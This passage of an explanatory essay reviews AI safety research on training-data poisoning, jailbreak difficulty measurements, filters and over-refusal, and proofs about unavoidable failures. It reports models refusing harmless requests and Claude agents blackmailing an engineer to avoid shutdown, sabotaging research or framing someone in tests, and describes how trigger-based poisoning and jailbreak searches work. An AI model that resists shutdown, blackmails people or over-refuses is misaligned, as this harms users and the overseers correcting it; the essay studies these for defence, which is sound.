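Retraining was also cheap for models that process proteins instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Strict filtering did more damage to the larger models' abilities with viral proteins, and restoring those abilities cost more. Even for the largest model, restoring them took only about $80 of computing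 time and access to the missing sequences.

The effects of filtering training data are likely to last longer in a closed chatbot, because users cannot freely retrain it. The filtered-out facts can reach the model only through the prompt or a search tool.

### A few hundred bad documents

Developers might hope that as training data grows, the good text will dilute any bad text a filter misses. The largest test of this involved poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden fault. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount.

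The researchers planted a harmless fault, which was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data, then compared the models' continuations of 300 texts with and without the trigger.

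The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, the larger model would have needed about 22 times as many documents, or more than 5,000. The additional clean data therefore did not prevent the attack. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

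The model may fail on every prompt that ends with the trigger, but ordinary users never type the trigger, so the failure rate in real conversations is practically zero. Random test prompts would not reveal such a fault, but an attacker who knows the trigger needs only one attempt to cause a failure.

The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a leading chatbot dangerous. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether safety training would remove the fault. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

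In a test closer to a real jailbreak, they poisoned the later stage of training. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results are for deliberately poisoned training data, and ordinary errors may have different effects. Clean text hardly ever contains the attacker's trigger, so it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. A common misconception, however, appears alongside many pages that correct it.

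### When good behaviour does not carry over

Safety training can cover only a sample of the situations a model will encounter. Suppose every refusal in the training examples follows a plainly worded English request in a chat. The model might learn to refuse dangerous requests in general, or only those in that form. Both rules fit the examples, so the developer cannot tell which one the model has learned until somebody tries a dangerous request in another form. Howe and colleagues' classifiers had a similar gap when the attack string was moved to the beginning of the text.

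Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4. Nearly all its safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In a later test, the model was an agent with access to a fictional company's email. It could read there that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, and in many runs it blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training. They argue that in situations this training did not cover, the model reverted to patterns from its original training text, which includes many stories about rogue AI. On a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

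The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
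| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, although the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. Training on advice to users facing dilemmas worked as well as the best of the test-like examples and used 1/28 of the text, even though the advice involved no tools and the model faced no dilemma itself. But the advice had to be good. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the failure rate was 19%.

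The advantage of training on advice was clearer in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations than the test. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

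Training on a test can thus stop a model from failing on the test's own prompts while it still fails on others. The developer then loses a way to detect the problem before solving it. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak.

Training on material very different from the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training with rewards. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises also made the model improve faster, even though it never needed the tools.

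These results show that safety training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that it usually does. The experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't cover. They add that the methods may work less well as models become more capable.

### Refusing harmless requests

A developer can reduce successful jailbreaks by making a model refuse more readily, but the model will also refuse more harmless requests. These needless refusals are failures too, and a test made only of harmful requests would not reveal them.

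Safety measures can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones because harmless requests are so much more common. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested guard models, which are separate models that check prompts for a chatbot, on questions about biology. Llama Guard 3 caught 84.5% of the dangerous prompts but also flagged 11.3% of the harmless ones. Suppose one biology question in 1,000 is dangerous. In a million questions, the guard would then stop 845 dangerous ones and about 113,000 harmless ones, or 134 harmless questions for every dangerous one. The ratio would be lower if everyday harmless questions looked less suspicious than those in the test. These figures are for a guard model, and a chatbot's own refusals could be more or less accurate.

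Changing how readily a model refuses does not make it better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues found this when they turned on reasoning. To reduce both errors at once, a model has to get better at recognising what is dangerous, and making it larger may not be enough. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a classifier with 340 million parameters caught slightly fewer dangerous prompts than a version with 110 million. Training on biomedical text helped more. After the researchers removed telltale keywords from the prompts, a classifier trained on biomedical text still caught 80% of the dangerous ones, while one trained on general text caught 54%.

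A model trained on filtered data might not recognise dangerous questions about a subject it has read nothing about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

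Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model could recognise medicine simply because the words were unfamiliar. That would help it refuse a whole subject, but would not help it pick out the dangerous questions within it. In a related test, filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious diseases. A chatbot with the same weakness might refuse a doctor's question about treating an infection along with a request for help spreading one.

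## How much effort does it take to break the best-protected chatbots?

Companies protect their chatbots most strongly on a few dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, where they combine safety training with filters and account monitoring. Specialist testers have kept finding ways past these protections, so some now report how much work it took. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the hours its experts need, and FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars.

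### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks. To count, a jailbreak must reliably extract forbidden information that is almost as accurate as what an equally capable model without safeguards would give. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the testers had found one for every system they had tested.

The clearest sign of progress comes from tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Testers took ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the newer one. They broke the older system with an attack that was already public, but had to develop a new one to get past the newer system's safeguards. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

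The same team found a gap almost as large between subjects, about 30-fold, and a smaller one between companies, about tenfold.

| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both on biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harms and on biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

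Davies, who leads the team, calls expert time a "pretty rough" metric. Each figure comes from one group of specialists testing a model they do not name. The testers also get better with practice, so the 40-fold difference may understate how much the safeguards improved. A beginner would need far longer than an expert to develop a new attack, but anyone can copy one that an expert has published.

Intelligence does not easily explain the gap between the five-hour and ten-minute results, because both came from the same model. UK AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and where it uses them. A filter built to recognise biological misuse does not stop other requests. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because a filter can block them broadly without annoying many people. Even within a protected subject, the testers found some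 harmful requests that a model answered without any jailbreak.

Capability is only weakly linked to robustness, and it can help attackers. If a model understands an unusual language or encoding that its filter does not, an attacker can write prompts in it to get past the filter.

Figures from 2026 suggest that strong protection has spread beyond biology. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In June, Davies wrote that the team had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That jailbreak worked for single questions and answers. After two more days, the team could sometimes make the model use tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies described this as substantial progress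 towards a universal jailbreak, so they did not yet have one.

These results can't extend the trend from the 2025 tests because the models, subjects and definitions of success all changed. Nobody has published a repeat of the seven-hour test on a current system.

### The same attacks on four models

AISI does not name the models behind most of its figures, so customers cannot use the figures to choose a chatbot. FAR.AI attacks all the models it tests in the same way and names them on a leaderboard it launched in July 2026.

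The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester built another 500 by hand, without tailoring them to any particular model. The researchers tried the combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity.

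Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they filtered the combinations in three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
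|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Testing Grok 4.5 cost roughly $3,700 in total and found 63. Expertise made a large difference when the model was weak. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. On the two strongest models, the expert's choices did no better than the random ones.

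A newer version of a model was not always safer. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also withstood every combination.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the ranking. *AI Security Leaderboard* also estimates the cost for an attacker who tests each combination briefly, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes. This second estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. It puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Of the four domains in which Grok was broken, cybersecurity is the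 cheapest by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive by the second estimate. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

These prices cover only computing, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting without them would also have to spend time building them. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

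The tests found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps partly because the automated judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in that domain. If it missed a third of every combination's successes, even a combination that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten combinations passed the bar in biology on Grok 4.3, but they still make the negative results for the other two models weaker evidence than they appear.

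Judge error is a less likely explanation for the clean results of the Claude and GPT models. Human labellers checked 200 answers that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave to jailbreak attempts and found no real jailbreaks.

### How finding nothing leads to a price

FAR.AI never spent $14,000 on a successful attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is a lower limit that follows from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations in the whole pool do. An attacker who draws from the same pool would then need, on average, more than

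1,000 / 3 ≈ 333

combinations to find one that works. Multiplying by the cost of testing a combination gives the limit. FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 implies about $43 for each:

333 × $43 ≈ $14,300,

which matches apart from rounding.

This limit depends on how many combinations the tester tried. For the same model, the calculation would give about $1,400 after 100 failed combinations and about $140,000 after 10,000. FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 for all 12 pairs of model and domain in which it found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5. The real cost could be slightly above the limit or far above it, and if no combination in the pool works, this search would fail regardless of spending.

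The limit is also an average, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, the chance of finding one among the first 100 would be

1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 26%,

at a cost of about $4,300.

More importantly, the calculation covers only attacks from FAR.AI's pool. The researchers left out every method that adjusts the attack to the model's answers, because these cost too much to run on this scale. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore good for exposing weak protection but cannot be used to distinguish between two strong systems.

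AISI partly succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in June, but FAR.AI's combinations achieved nothing comparable in July, which illustrates the gap. The comparison is inexact because AISI's jailbreak was not universal and Anthropic added a new filter between the two tests. Still, the $14,000 figure does not mean that a determined specialist would fail after spending that much.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A poor result is easier to interpret, because it means that publicly known attacks work on a model even though other companies already have defences against them. Attackers can choose among chatbots, so a refusal from the best-protected one protects the public only to the extent that weaker ones cannot give the same help.

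### What filters add and what they cost

FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI used several layers of protection for ChatGPT Agent in July.

When a chatbot has a filter, an attacker's prompt must both get past the filter and get the model to help. If 10% of prompts would do the first, 10% would do the second, and the two were unrelated, only 1% would do both. The real figure would be higher for a disguise that works on both, and lower for one that hides the request so well that the model cannot follow it. A filter also lets developers respond faster to a new jailbreak, because they can replace it without retraining the model.

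Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and developers have to choose which mistake they prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the filters block anyway. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that shifts the filter's boundary slightly may unlock only harmless help, but ordinary users get more refusals. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier release.

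The reported drawbacks of earlier filters were small. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's filters caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests (3,800 in a million) and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, lowered the refusal rate to 0.05% (500 in a million). They used a filter that needs little computing to check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. This helped reduce the computing needed to run the system to about a fortieth of what their starting design used.

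In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A model that rarely refuses everyday requests can still refuse particular users often. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. The filters flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched the work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The 0.05% and 35% figures come from different filters and different prompt distributions, so comparing them does not show how much the wider margin increased refusals.

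Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept the test's private questions for that period.

Outsiders still have no standard way to weigh these drawbacks against the protection that safeguards provide. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how often those safeguards block harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each version of a product, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards.

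### One jailbreak and a worldwide suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable chatbots, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government responded to a disputed jailbreak by ordering the company to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

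The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Neither side disputed that the technique had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about whether that mattered.

Anthropic argued that the technique unlocked nothing dangerous. Its staff tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that thousands of hours of outside and internal testing had found no universal jailbreak. The company added that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any company at present, and that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It argued that companies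 could hardly release new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its account of the Amazon report is not neutral. But it was right to compare with other models, because a jailbreak adds to the danger only if it gives an attacker help that is not already easy to get elsewhere.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic, the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Users therefore got more refusals because of a fix for a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

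### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute might have been shorter if the two sides had agreed beforehand on how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for four questions:

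- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, reviewers rate it CJS-0 and the assessment ends. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would probably have got that rating. Otherwise, reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak exposed a serious flaw in widely used software.

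Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. If somebody had jailbroken a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, even though the model would behave identically, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

The scale therefore measures danger, not how well the safeguards work. A jailbreak's rating can fall as competitors' models improve, even if the company never fixes the hole in its filters. The same jailbreak's rating can also rise if the developer puts a more capable model behind the same filter. So a severity rating cannot replace figures such as AISI's hours or FAR.AI's prices, which measure how hard the jailbreak was to find.

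Jailbreaks can also be rated or counted only if somebody reports them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

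By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In June, the company had argued that strong filters and monitoring made it reasonable to release a model despite the occasional narrow jailbreak. The pause is consistent with that argument, because a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable successor.

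## Is there a proof that failures must always remain?

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any company at present, which is a judgment about current methods. Some researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that failures must remain however well a developer trains and protects a model.

No proof that failures must always remain can cover every chatbot. A program that answers every message with the same apology never gives dangerous help, so no jailbreak can succeed against it. Any such proof has to assume that the model remains useful, or that some bad behaviour survives its training. How well the proof applies to real chatbots depends on how well they fit those assumptions.

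### A rare behaviour that a prompt makes common

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. For any piece of text,

P(text) = a · P_bad(text) + (1 − a) · P_good(text),

where a is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. It is as if the software chose one of two writers at random, with probability a of choosing the bad one, and let that writer produce the whole text.

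Someone who reads the start of a text can revise their guess about who is writing it. A prompt changes the weights in the same way. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after the prompt are

a/(1 − a) × P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt).

Suppose that each unit of the prompt adds b to the logarithm of the second ratio. For small a, the first ratio is nearly equal to a, so after n units

log-odds ≈ bn − log(1/a).

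The odds are even when this is zero, which happens at

n ≈ log(1/a)/b.

If the bad component always fails and the good one never does, the bad component's weight equals the prompt's elicitation probability. In that case, the prompt enters the failure region for t = 0.5 at this length.

| Initial weight of the bad component | Units needed if b = 0.5 | Units needed if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 1 |
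| 1 in a million | 28 | 3 |
| 1 in a trillion | 55 | 6 |

Reducing the bad component's weight from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the required prompt length. Even a weight of 1 in 10^100 would require a prompt of only about 460 units at b = 0.5.

In the theorem itself, the units are sentences and the bad component has an average behaviour score below zero, on a scale from −1 to +1. A prompt exists that brings the whole model's score to within ε of the bad component's level, and its length is at most

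(log(1/a) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/b.

For a = one in a million, b = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 35 sentences instead of 28.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for models from the Llama family, using behaviours such as making anti-immigration statements. They put log(1/a) between 18 and 30, which corresponds to initial weights between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. Each sentence added between 5 and 20 to the log-odds. For one safety-trained model, the predicted turning point was about three sentences, close to what they observed. They could not isolate the true components of a model, so they substituted copies retrained to behave badly. They did not test whether a model would give accurate instructions for a weapon.

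Safety training may also raise b, which in these experiments was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the same model before safety training. If training reduces a from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a trillion but raises b from 1 to 5, the required length falls from 6.9 sentences to 5.5, even though the bad behaviour becomes a billion times rarer without a prompt. Wolf and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that safety training generally raises b.

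### Where the argument could break down

The theorem assumes little by splitting a model into two components, because one can always divide a probability distribution into parts, for example by the source of the training text. But it also requires the bad component to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, which excludes a component that usually behaves badly but becomes cautious when a prompt looks like an attack.

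The mixture also has to describe the prompt and the answer as one continuous text. A model that only continues text may well follow a hostile opening with more hostility. But developers train chatbots to distinguish the user's messages from their own, and a chatbot could learn not to answer a hostile user with hostility. In that case b might be close to zero.

Nor does b have to stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues show that their argument survives if b shrinks slowly as the prompt gets longer. If the total contribution of n units grows only as b√n, even odds require

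n ≈ (log(1/a)/b)²,

or about 760 units for a = one in a million and b = 0.5. The argument fails if the contributions shrink fast enough. If the first unit adds 0.5 and every later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 1. No prompt could then reach the 13.8 needed for even odds.

Whether a can be zero depends on the behaviour. Safety training usually makes bad answers rarer but not impossible, and the table shows that this helps little under these assumptions. Filtering the training data, by contrast, may leave no component that reliably gives accurate instructions for a weapon.

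The theorem covers some protections outside the model. Companies often put their own instructions before the user's message, and the prompt length that guarantees failure then grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. A system can also write many answers and return the best-behaved one. Choosing from N answers adds log(N)/b units to the required prompt, or about 14 units for 1,000 answers at b = 0.5. A long enough prompt makes all 1,000 answers bad, and the system must still return one. The theorem does not account for real filters, which can return no answer.

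A short prompt can also be hard to find among the enormous number of possible prompts. The proof relies on access to the bad component, which attackers don't have.

### Harmful answers that survive training

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides each prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker may change only the query, as in jailbreaks that disguise the same dangerous request in different ways. As with the failure region, a prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold.

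Their first theorem concerns the model before safety training. If it reproduces its training text closely, and that text contains enough harmful material, it will also reproduce the harmful material. The second theorem concerns the model after safety training. The attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak is at least

1 − γ(1 − Φ(h + ε√(n − 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of possible answers to the request. The number h rises with the share of those answers that are harmful, and ε is how far the attacker can shift the answer probabilities. The factor γ is large if training has concentrated the model in a region too safe for the attacker to get it out of.

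This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, which is realistic for most safety training but less so for a model that never saw the dangerous facts. The second is that the attacker can shift the probabilities by ε, so the theorem assumes that rewording has an effect and doesn't prove it. Making the model less sensitive to wording would reduce ε, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

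Suppose n − 1 is 10,000, ε is 0.05 and h is 0. Then Φ(5) is so close to 1 that the term in brackets is about 3 in 10 million. The attacker is almost certain to succeed if γ is 1, but if γ is 10 million, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. A γ of 1 describes training that leaves every possible set of answer probabilities equally likely, whereas safety training is meant to favour the safe ones. Large values of γ are therefore plausible, so the theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is stronger than the result.

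The analysis did suggest an improvement to safety training. Developers often penalise a model during this training for moving too far from its earlier version, so that it stays helpful. Su and colleagues argue that this also preserves harmful answers. For harmful requests, they instead based the penalty on the earlier version's answers to a safer form of the request. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 36.95% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another set, so most of the successful attacks still worked.

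### Limits of filters

A proof about the model alone does not show whether the whole system can fail, because a filter can block the model's answer. Researchers have therefore also looked for limits on what filters can do.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that whether an output's meaning makes it forbidden can be undecidable, so no procedure gives the right verdict in every case. Several permitted answers can also combine into a forbidden one. The paper concludes that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and not expect better language models to solve it. But a filter can be useful without being right every time, and it can also block doubtful cases.

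*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography are hard and that the filter has much less computing power than the model. The filter must also let harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem shows that no efficient filtering method works for every model, but leaves open whether one could work for a particular chatbot.

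A similar theorem applies to filters that check answers, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It matters only when harm is hard to recognise, because a filter can block any answer whose harm it can easily detect. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a business plan with hidden harmful effects than to plainly written instructions for a weapon.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters that have no access to a model's inner workings. That is a fair conclusion about guarantees that must hold for every model, but the tests by AISI and FAR.AI suggest that filters can still make attacks much harder.

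### Errors close to almost every point

An image classifier can be right almost all the time and still have an error close to nearly every picture. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) offered a geometric explanation for this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.

"Adversarial Spheres" replaced pictures with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres shared a centre and had radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to say which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, a small neural network made no errors on 20 million new ones. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1 in 7 million, with 95% confidence.

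A targeted search still found errors on the spheres. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The squares of the n coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

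Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere. To keep these errors as far as possible from other points, it would have to gather them all in a cap around one pole. A coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, and 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The cap therefore starts at a height of about

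2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10.

Since most points are near the equator, most are only about 0.10 from the cap. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer on average. In general, if μ is the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

| Error rate | Greatest average distance, 500 dimensions | Greatest average distance, 10,000 dimensions |
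|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.060 |

Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion moves the errors only about 2.6 times as far away. A model can therefore become much more reliable on random inputs without becoming much harder to fool with small changes to those inputs.

The argument depends on the error rate staying above zero. Gilmer and colleagues used 50 million points to train a network whose design suited the task, and it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no errors in a random test, but most of its 500 learned coefficients were wrong, and it misclassified some points outside the test.

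Real pictures also leave more room for improvement than the spheres do. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate on handwritten digits, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data, yet was an average distance of 6.59 away. A classifier could therefore, in principle, become far more robust without making fewer errors on ordinary digits. They did not claim that robustness was impossible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere argument is probably not enough on its own to explain adversarial examples in practice.

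### From spheres to text

Text changes by whole characters or tokens, so a prompt cannot be moved by 0.1. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to such inputs, measuring distance by the number of parts that differ. If an input has n independently chosen parts, and the classifier's error rate does not shrink towards zero as n grows, then changing some multiple of √n parts is enough to turn most inputs into errors.

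A standard inequality for independent variables gives concrete numbers. The average number of changes needed to reach an error is at most

√(n log(1/μ)/2).

At an error rate of 1%, the number of changes is about 30 in a text of 400 words (8% of the words) and about 152 in a text of 10,000 words (1.5%).

However, the words in a real text depend on one another. Replacing 30 words of a 400-word prompt without regard to the others will probably produce nonsense, and Mahloujifar and colleagues do not show that sensible texts have errors nearby. The replacements could also change the question. If "car wash" becomes "coffee shop", the correct answer to the walking question changes too, so the two prompts are close only in the number of words that differ.

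There is no agreed measure of distance between prompts that would avoid this problem. Distance hardly matters for jailbreaks, since an attacker can write anything. The geometric argument is more relevant to odd prompts, where a small change to a sensible question produces a wrong answer.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

A system can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that people can exploit, as the board game Go shows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, mostly by getting KataGo to form a ring around some stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger in time. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without help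 from a computer.

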